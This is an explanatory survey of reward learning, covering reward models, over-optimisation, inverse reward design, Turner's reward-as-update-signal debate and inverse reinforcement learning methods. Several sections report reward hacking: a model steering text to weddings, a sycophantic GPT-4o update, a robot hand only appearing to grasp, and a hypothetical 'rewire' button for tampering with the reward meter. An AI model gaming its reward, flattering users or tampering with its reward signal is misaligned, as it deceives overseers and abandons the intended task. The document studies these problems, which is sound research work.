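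Once the reward model is ready, engineers usually freeze it and train the policy to get high scores from it. Freezing keeps the policy's task constant, which has the benefits described earlier. It also saves the money and time needed to collect new human comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to retrain the reward model after every policy update, even on existing comparisons.

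However, a frozen reward model goes out of date as the policy changes, because it was trained on the initial policy's answers and the trained policy generates different ones. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons of the old answers would not solve this, because the reward model generally cannot match human judgement exactly. Training finds the best compromise for the old answers, but a different compromise would suit the new ones. They occasionally retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial policy to generate one answer in a pair and twice as likely to generate the other, that pair counts six times. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, this produced better policies than the standard method without any new labels.

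### Over-optimisation

A policy that keeps improving its score from an imperfect reward model can learn behavior its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an incident from Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI, when his team accidentally trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored especially well, so the language model learned to steer its text towards a wedding, whatever the prompt.

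Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect systematically, using models of the GPT-3 generation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

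They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The coefficients α and β are fitted to each experiment and are unrelated to the step size above. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to 0 when d = 5. For best-of-n, β was smaller with larger proxy models, so the score declined more slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

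Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may continue to reward length long after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the true score still rises, though more slowly than the proxy.

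Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy still gets high scores on new prompts, but the scores no longer measure what people want. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF, which is logically too strong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its values are wrong, but it ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the best of more and more answers does no systematic harm. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds.

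In practice, the proxy score and the gold score it stands in for often diverge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found this when the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. In a medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a related failure in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's own measurements.

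More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of an answer as picking from random draws. Their theory limits the improvement in true reward to roughly

σ √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 would increase it by only about 41 per cent. The formula also suggests letting the policy move further only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, since further movement risks over-optimisation.

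They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward and the plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two. It does rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, which explained only 57 per cent.

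A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test also does not reliably predict how useful it will be in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write out their judgements. Models that reasoned before judging did better on fixed tests than models that gave only an answer, but they usually produced worse policies when used for training. Larger reward models generally produced better policies, even when they were already larger than the policy being trained.

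### Updating the reward model during training

One response to over-optimisation is to keep collecting judgements and update the reward model as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift towards this approach. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same movement d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69βd, but the eleventh adds less than 0.1βd. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

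In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both models after every batch of 64 comparisons. Earlier methods of this kind had improved for a while and then collapsed, which they prevented by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. Their reward model also estimated its own uncertainty from the disagreement among 100 small networks. For each prompt, the system generated sixteen answers and asked for a judgement on the pair the networks disagreed about most. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000.

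The judgements came from another reward model, based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the result may not carry over fully to human raters. It still shows that a learner can make good progress while its reward changes. The Gemini-based model was the fixed standard, and the learner's reward model was a changing estimate of it.

None of these methods addresses the gap between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves this gap out, and mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted the raters' judgements perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour.

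### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a hand-written reward function as evidence about what the engineer wanted. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and forgets that the robot might encounter lava. Her reward function doesn't score lava sensibly, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

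The method assumes that Alice chose a reward that worked well on the maps she had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights in the reward she wrote, w* the weights in her true reward, and M̃ the training environment. A robot optimising w̃ there would encounter certain features, such as squares of grass, and φ̃ is the average count of each. The probability that Alice would write w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

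Here w*·φ̃ is the true reward that the robot's behaviour would earn on the training maps, and β represents Alice's skill as a designer. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. The robot must therefore know her options and how it would have behaved under each, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains.

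The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z. The robot learns a good deal about grass from her reward, but its belief about lava doesn't change. The same reasoning applies to the patient in the two rooms. If the bed was always in B when the engineer wrote the reward, "be in room B" and "be with the patient" fit the evidence equally well, so the robot has reason to hesitate when the nurses move the bed.

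Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose it assigns equal probability to lava having a weight of −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot maximising expected reward would cross lava to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample a set of possible rewards and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. In their simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that treated the given reward as correct, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The improvement was smaller when the reward depended on a classifier that could misclassify lava as the target.

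This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method fails if none of the rewards the robot considers is close to the true one. Although it treats the written reward as fallible, it still assumes that Alice has a fixed true reward, which the robot has to infer.

A theorist can treat the true reward as unknown without building that uncertainty into the agent. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward is a random variable, but the agent optimises a proxy for it. In assistance games, which a later section covers, the learner gathers evidence about the objective while it acts.

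### Reward signals as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx extends the idea to every reward signal an animal receives. The paper starts from a conflict between two things people expect of reward. They expect it to be a simple innate signal that a learning rule can use, such as the response to sweet food, and they also expect it to be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. If people ultimately sought the innate signal, they would pursue love and science only as ways to get more of it. If reward were instead the achievement of goals such as proving a theorem, something else would have to explain how people acquire those goals.

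His solution is to separate the two roles. What the agent is trying to achieve is a hidden quantity that he calls basic value, and the signal is evidence about it, much as the light reaching the retina is evidence about distance. In his "evidentialist" MDP, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each transition. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on the transition and on θ, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

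new P(θ) ∝ old P(θ) × P(o | s, a, s′, θ)

An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the signal is the target.

An agent need not do this Bayesian calculation to learn the right values. It can feed the observation into the TD update as if it were the reward. With a table of states and the usual conditions for TD learning, the estimates converge to the true values if the signal is unbiased, that is, if its average for each transition equals the basic value:

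E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

Suppose an apple has a basic value of 1 and gives a signal of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Over many apples, the errors cancel out and the agent learns the right value. In de Font-Reaulx's example of failure, the agent's basic value is healthy eating but its signal is sugar. If sweets have a basic value of −1 and reliably give a signal of 2, more experience makes the agent more confident in the wrong value.

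When the signal is unbiased, the theory adds little to the mathematics. An ordinary MDP already allows random rewards and takes their average as the target, so the same TD learner would learn the same values. The two accounts differ when the signal is biased, in which case the agent needs other information to correct the bias. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

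It is also unclear what makes a signal misleading for an animal. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, which is to regulate motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of it accurate. For a machine, we can judge the signal against what the designer intended.

### Preferences as predictions

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, uses "prediction" in yet another sense. The agent has a model of what it expects to observe, and its preferences are part of that model. An animal that needs warmth assigns a high probability to being warm, and when it is cold it acts to make the prediction come true. In the two rooms, an agent might predict that it will be in B with probability 0.9 and in A with probability 0.1. The logarithms of these numbers, −0.11 and −2.30, act as rewards for being in each room. In the full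 theory, the agent also values actions that reduce its uncertainty. It revises its ordinary predictions when they turn out wrong, but it keeps the preferred ones and acts to make them true. As long as those preferences stay constant, they work much like a fixed reward function.

### Turner's view of reward as an update signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that a trained agent need not aim at reward. He focuses on policy-gradient methods, which make a network more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. Reward, he writes, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, someone who enjoys a slice of pizza becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts and actions that led to it. Those thoughts were probably about friends and food, so the person comes to want pizza with friends, and not necessarily reward.

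Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. He thinks that once the robot works out what the button does, it probably still would not seize it, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, not a tendency to seek presses. It might also foresee that pressing the button would change its aims and leave rubbish on the floor. He does not think convergence guarantees like the one for Q-learning undermine this argument, because they assume the robot tries every action in every state, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

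Christiano objected in the comments on the essay that training selects whatever policy earns the most reward. A system that understands its situation well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Turner replies in the essay that training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution, for example, selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals that pursue it as such.

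That reply works best when reward and task completion almost always coincide. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that with human feedback the two may differ slightly everywhere, so an agent could nearly always get slightly more reward by predicting what the rater will score highly. Research on over-optimisation supports his claim that the two differ, but it doesn't establish what goal the policy has learned. The language model that wrote about weddings may have learned only to write about weddings, with no concept of a score.

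Jacob Cannell made a different objection, that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward, and would normally go for it. Turner answered that people learned to avoid vices by noticing how habits grow, long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain. Steven Byrnes agreed with much of the essay, but would have said that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward, rather than that it "won't". Byrnes's version is easier to defend, because the outcome depends on the algorithm, what the agent happens to try, and what it already wants when it discovers the button.

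### A switch that changes the reward

Suppose each of the two rooms gets a third button, "rewire". Pressing it earns nothing on that step, but the reward meter shows 5 on every later step, whatever the learner does. The patient is in room B, and the engineer wanted the learner to stay there.

If the meter reading is the goal, rewiring is the optimal policy, with a return of 0.9 × 50 = 45 compared with 10 for staying in B. A TD learner that has tried the button, and whose state records whether the meter has been rewired, will learn to predict these returns correctly. Its prediction errors fall to zero, so nothing in the learning process indicates a problem.

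With a reward model, the result depends on how the agent uses it. An agent that maximises its future reward still has a reason to rewire the meter. An agent that uses its current reward model to score a plan to rewire the meter may reject the plan, since a person would probably disapprove. But a frozen model trained without any comparisons involving rewiring can only extrapolate, and its score may be wrong.

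Under inverse reward design, the agent knows that the engineer wrote the reward for rooms without a "rewire" button. In those rooms, a high meter reading and time with the patient always went together, so the agent can't tell from the written reward which of them the engineer cared about. Pressing "rewire" in B and then staying there is worth 45 if the meter matters, but 9 if the patient matters, because the agent loses one step. Never rewiring is worth 10 either way. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore never presses the button, while an agent that maximises the expected return presses it if it thinks the chance that the meter matters is more than about 3 per cent.

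De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational evidentialist agent would not tamper, because it would be creating misleading evidence about its own goal. Bayes' rule partly supports this argument. After rewiring, a reading of 5 is certain whatever the true θ, so it gives the agent no information about θ, and the agent has lost a source of evidence. But this only protects an agent that understands what the button does. A simple TD learner that treats the signal as unbiased would still learn a value of 50. An active-inference agent is equally vulnerable if it predicts high meter readings, and less vulnerable if it predicts being with the patient.

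According to Turner, whether the agent presses "rewire" depends on its history. A policy that has only ever earned reward by staying with the patient has no particular tendency to press it. But training usually involves some random exploration, and a learner with a 1 per cent chance of pressing the button at each step has a 63 per cent chance of pressing it at least once in 100 steps. The high rewards that follow would then make it more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping such a button out of reach until the agent can understand its effects. Even then, as his colleague Quintin Pope remarked, an agent that doesn't care about reward might want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change the agent's values.

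## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, whereas inverse reward design infers an engineer's aims from the reward function the engineer wrote.

In 1964, before inverse reinforcement learning was a field, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which cost functions a given controller minimises, for linear systems with a linear control rule. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) then showed that if the cost may include products of the state and the control, every linear system with simple feedback is optimal for some quadratic cost, so finding one is no achievement.

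*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) brought the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour into machine learning. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell wanted computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward function transfers to new conditions better than a policy does.

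### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest case. The observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the demonstrator's action in every state, and assumes these actions are optimal. The reward depends only on the state, so it is a list R with one number per state. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) derive the condition R must satisfy.

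Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrated actions, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Let Pₐ be the same table for an alternative action. The values of the demonstrator's policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ is below 1.

The demonstrator's policy is optimal if no alternative action in any state would do better. The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, so it cancels, and only the expected value of the next state matters. The requirement is P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state and for every alternative. Substituting the formula for V gives

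(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

A reward function makes the demonstrated policy optimal if and only if it passes this test.

In the two-room example, suppose that being in room A earns R_A and being in room B earns R_B. The demonstrator presses "move" in A and "stay" in B. Both presses lead to B and both alternatives lead to A, so the condition is V(B) ≥ V(A). With γ = 0.9, V(B) = 10R_B and V(A) = R_A + 9R_B, which reduces the condition to R_B ≥ R_A. The observer learns only that B is at least as rewarding as A.

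Any constant reward satisfies the condition, including a reward of 0 everywhere. If every state has the same reward, every state also has the same value, so all actions are equally good and the left-hand side is 0.

### Choosing one reward by its margin

Ng and Russell therefore added two rules of thumb for choosing among the rewards that pass, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains. A good reward should make the demonstrated action much better than the next best one, and it should be small, preferably 0 in most states. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the observer looks for the R that maximises

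Σ over states of [ P₁V − max over a of PₐV ] − c Σ |R(s)|

subject to the condition above and to a limit on the size of each reward. The number c sets the strength of the preference for small rewards. Without the limit, the observer could often enlarge the margin forever by multiplying all the rewards.

Since V is a linear function of R, the observer maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear programme, and standard software reliably finds the best solution overall, not just one that is better than nearby solutions.

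Each of the two rooms contributes a margin of R_B − R_A. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and c is below 2, the solution is 1 for B and −1 for A. If c is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the solution is 0 for both rooms. If the observer allows no negative rewards and c is small, the solution is 1 for B and 0 for A. The demonstrations are the same in each case, so the differences come entirely from the observer's settings.

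Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16 × 16 grid in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Given the complete optimal policy, the method found a reward in 1.65 seconds. The optimal policy for that reward agreed with the original policy in 94 per cent of squares.

The method works poorly if the demonstrator isn't consistently optimal for a single reward. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a snake game where a new prize appears elsewhere whenever the player collects one. The player might cross the same square moving left at one time and right at another, and the linear programme is then likely to return a reward of 0 everywhere. They solve this by cutting the record wherever the prize moves and inferring a separate reward for each stretch. The reward is still fixed within each stretch, and someone has to know where to cut. In their test, they supplied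 the cutting points themselves.

### Matching what the demonstrator accumulates

Most records of behaviour don't cover every state. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) devised a method that needs only a sample of demonstrations and doesn't assume that they are optimal. Their motivating example is driving, which both could do competently, though neither believed they could write down how a good driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and the safety of pedestrians.

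They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as "the car is in the right lane" or "the car has just hit another car":

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s) = w·φ(s)

The features φ are known and the weights w are not. Each policy π has *feature expectations* μ(π), the discounted amount of each feature that it accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

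The value of the policy is then w·μ(π). In the two-room example, the features can be "in A" and "in B". A demonstrator who starts in A spends one step there and then stays in B, so the feature expectations are 1 and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the value is w_A + 9w_B. Any other policy with feature expectations of 1 and 9 has the same value, whatever the weights are.

This is why the learner can match the demonstrator's performance without recovering the reward. If its feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its value is also within ε of the demonstrator's for every set of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. We assume the true weights are among these, so the learner doesn't need to identify them. If the demonstrator also cares about something the features leave out, the learner may do worse, by an amount that grows with the omitted part of the reward.

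To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. It looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats that policy by the largest possible margin, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It adds the new policy to a list, looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats everything on the list, and so on. When the largest margin falls to ε, it stops. Abbeel and Ng prove that this happens after a number of rounds that depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. They also prove that, to succeed with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs no more than about

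2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. This is a cautious bound. For the two rooms, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 1,750, although one demonstration is enough because nothing in the example is random.

The result is a list of policies. The designer can test them and pick one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run. A mixture may match the demonstrator on average without ever behaving like them. For example, if the only feature were a car's position across a three-lane road, a learner that drove in the left lane on half of its runs and in the right lane on the other half would match a demonstrator who always drives in the middle.

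Abbeel and Ng tried the method on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. The method needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the demonstrator's performance than a learner that copied the demonstrator's action in states it had seen and acted at random elsewhere. The test favoured their method, since the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features they supplied.

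They also built a simulated motorway, on which the learner's car went faster than all the others and sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds for each style, they chose a policy by inspection.

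| Driving style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
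| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The learned policies reproduced all five styles recognisably, though sometimes only roughly. For example, the nasty demonstrator divided the time equally between the middle and right lanes, while the learned policy spent 32 per cent in the middle lane and 58 per cent in the right. Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees nothing about the weights. Most of them make sense, but the last driver, who was supposed to be indifferent to collisions, still received a slightly positive weight for them.

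Arora and Doshi describe a later variant by Umar Syed and colleagues that treats the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the weights least favourable to that policy. If the learner knows in advance which features are good and which are bad, it can sometimes outperform a poor demonstrator.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The linear programme returns a single reward, with no indication of how many others would have fitted equally well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a probability distribution over rewards instead. The observer starts with a prior probability P(R) for each reward function and updates it after every observed action:

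P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R)

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; R)/λ)

The product Π runs over the observed pairs of states and actions. Q(s, a; R) is the optimal Q-value of the action if R were the reward, and λ is the temperature. The second formula is the behavioural model, the assumption that links the demonstrator's reward to their actions. It uses the same softmax rule as before, but with ordinary Q-values, which include no bonuses for randomness. Under this model, the demonstrator may make a mistake at any step but values each action as if all later actions would be optimal.

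Suppose an observer of the two rooms considers three rewards equally likely: 1 for staying in B, 1 for staying in A, and 0 for everything. At temperature 1, the first gives a 71 per cent chance of pressing "move" in A and an 87 per cent chance of pressing "stay" in B. The second gives 13 and 29 per cent, and the third gives 50 per cent for both. After seeing one "move" in A and one "stay" in B, the observer assigns the three rewards probabilities of 68, 4 and 28 per cent. Nine more presses of "stay" in B raise the first reward's probability to 99.7 per cent.

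The zero reward satisfies Ng and Russell's condition, but it is less probable here because a demonstrator with that reward would press buttons at random. The method also tolerates mistakes. If the demonstrator now presses "move" in B once, the probability of the first reward falls only to 98.9 per cent. Under Ng and Russell's condition, an observer who took both presses in B as optimal would have to conclude that the two buttons are equally good.

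However, if two rewards predict exactly the same choices, no demonstration changes their relative probability, so it stays as it was in the observer's prior. The next section covers which rewards predict the same choices.

An observer who wants a policy can average the rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and find the optimal policy for that average. This works because the value of any policy is linear in the reward. The distribution has other uses. Arora and Doshi describe an extension in which the learner requests demonstrations in the states where the demonstrator's choice is most uncertain. Another extension, by Michini and colleagues, divides a record into stretches with separate rewards and infers where to divide it, which Zhu and colleagues' method cannot do.

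Infinitely many rewards are possible, so Ramachandran and Amir approximate the distribution with a random walk. At each step the program proposes a slightly different reward, computes its Q-values, and accepts or rejects the proposal according to how probable the new reward is. Each proposal therefore requires solving a new MDP, and the walk may need thousands of proposals.

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) avoid most of this work by proposing Q-values and calculating the reward from them. In the earlier table for the two rooms, staying in A has a Q-value of 8.1 and the best Q-value in A is 9, so the reward for staying in A must be 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. This takes one subtraction instead of dozens of sweeps through the Bellman equation.

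### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues' *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) addresses the ambiguity of feature matching. Their companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), describes a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both figures by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

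Many probability distributions over paths match the demonstrator's average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it expresses no preference among paths beyond what the match requires. For deterministic dynamics, it has the form

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the total of each feature along the path, so w·f(path) is the reward for the whole path. Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable.

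The observer chooses the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The logarithm of a path's probability is w·f(path) − log Z, and the gradient of log Z is the average of f over all paths under the current weights. The gradient for the whole set of demonstrations is therefore

gradient = demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts

Suppose two routes differ only in that one crosses a bridge, and drivers take the bridge on 80 per cent of trips. With a weight of 0, the model predicts 50 per cent, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the weight on bridges rises. It stops rising at log 4, or about 1.39, when the bridge route is four times as probable as the other, which matches the observed 80 per cent. The demonstrated and expected counts are then equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies too. For deterministic dynamics the problem is convex, so following the gradient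 can't end at an inferior solution.

### The backward and forward passes

A city has far too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the expected counts in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination, where Z = 1, and works backwards, finding the total weight of all the routes from each junction:

Z(s, a) = exp(reward for road a) × Z(next junction)

Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a)

The probability of taking road a from junction s is Z(s, a)/Z(s). The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 at the origin and distributes it along the roads according to these probabilities. The total probability sent along each road is the expected number of times it is used. Multiplying this number by the road's features and summing over all roads gives the expected feature counts.

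Three equally good routes lead from a hotel to an airport. Routes 1 and 2 share a road out of the hotel and separate at a junction, while route 3 leaves by another road. If every road has a reward of 0, Z is 1 at the airport, 2 at the junction and 2 + 1 = 3 at the hotel. The model assigns a probability of two-thirds to the road to the junction and divides it equally between routes 1 and 2, so each of the three routes has a probability of one third.

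Ramachandran and Amir's behavioural model assigns different probabilities. Both roads out of the hotel lead to equally good routes, so each road has a probability of 50 per cent. Routes 1 and 2 share one road and have 25 per cent each, while route 3 has 50 per cent. Ziebart and colleagues object that a route becomes less probable merely because it has more forks, and that the best route may not be the most probable.

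The entropy-regularised policy described earlier also gives one third each. The logarithm of Z satisfies the modified Bellman equation for a temperature of 1 and no discounting. At the junction, the bonus for choosing at random is log 2, which makes the policy exactly twice as likely to take the road towards it as the other road.

People may not choose this way. If routes 1 and 2 differed only in which of two parallel side streets they used for the last hundred metres, the model would still predict that two-thirds of drivers head towards the junction. But a driver who thinks of them as one route might well take each road out of the hotel half the time.

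Random dynamics cause another problem. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Its backward pass averages the exponentials of values, which makes gambles look too attractive. Suppose one action gives a reward of 5 or −5 with equal probability, and another always gives 0. Both average 0, but the gamble has a weight of about 74 and the certain option has a weight of 1, so the model predicts that the demonstrator will gamble about 99 per cent of the time. Ziebart corrected this in 2010 with a version that averages the values themselves. The problem does not arise on a road map, where each turn always leads to the same road.

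### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues matched GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to a map with over 300,000 road segments. The records covered 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, the researchers used 20 per cent of the remaining trips for training and kept 7,403 for testing. They described each route with 22 features, which counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by type. They used the same weights for all drivers and destinations.

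Each model predicted a route for every test trip, given the trip's origin and destination. The table shows how much of the actual distance the predictions matched, and on how many trips they matched at least 90 per cent of it.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Softmax on ordinary Q-values | 77.30% | 50.37% |
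| The same weights, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum-margin planning (2006) looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route beats all others by a margin. Maximum entropy did best, and the researchers report that its lead was statistically significant. It matched only about one percentage point more of the distance than the best alternative, but 6.4 points more than the fastest route, so most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' preferences at all. The choice of model made a larger difference to the probabilities. Maximum entropy assigned the actual routes, on geometric average, about 2.9 times the probability that the softmax model did.

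A single fixed reward for 25 drivers at all hours can only be a kind of average. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites earlier research in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 trips followed the fastest route according to a commercial route planner. The paper also reports a survey of 21 students, who chose among seven routes between two familiar places under six conditions, including rush hour and fresh snow. At most eight students chose any one route under any condition, and only six kept to a single route under all six. Adding the weather and the time of day to the features would let a fixed reward capture some of this variation, but differences between drivers would require separate weights.

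### Neural networks in place of features

For all of these reward models, someone has to choose the features, and a weighted sum of them can't express every preference. For instance, a driver might like fast roads except near schools, but the sum captures this only if "fast road near a school" is a separate feature. A neural network can learn such combinations from simpler descriptions of the state.

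Maximum-entropy IRL adapts easily to neural networks. Its gradient shows whether the demonstrator visits each state more or less often than the model predicts, and training adjusts the network's reward for that state accordingly. Arora and Doshi trace this idea to a 2015 paper by Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues. With a neural network, the problem is no longer convex, so training may settle on an inferior solution. A flexible network can also represent many more rewards that fit the same demonstrations.

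Wulfmeier's method must solve an MDP after each change to the reward, and it requires known dynamics. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, removes both requirements. It trains a policy alongside the reward and uses paths sampled from that policy to estimate what the model predicts. Because the policy doesn't exactly match the model, the algorithm reweights the paths to correct for the difference. It then improves the reward a little, improves the policy a little on the new reward, and repeats. Adversarial imitation, which a later section covers, alternates in a similar way.

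### What it costs to compute

According to Arora and Doshi, solving the MDP is the most computationally demanding part of each iteration in most IRL methods. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, so ten variables with ten levels each give ten billion states. Zhu and colleagues' linear programme avoids solving the MDP repeatedly, but their code inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every state. This is easy for 256 squares, but for Pittsburgh's 300,000 road segments the inverse would have 90 billion entries and take up about 720 gigabytes.

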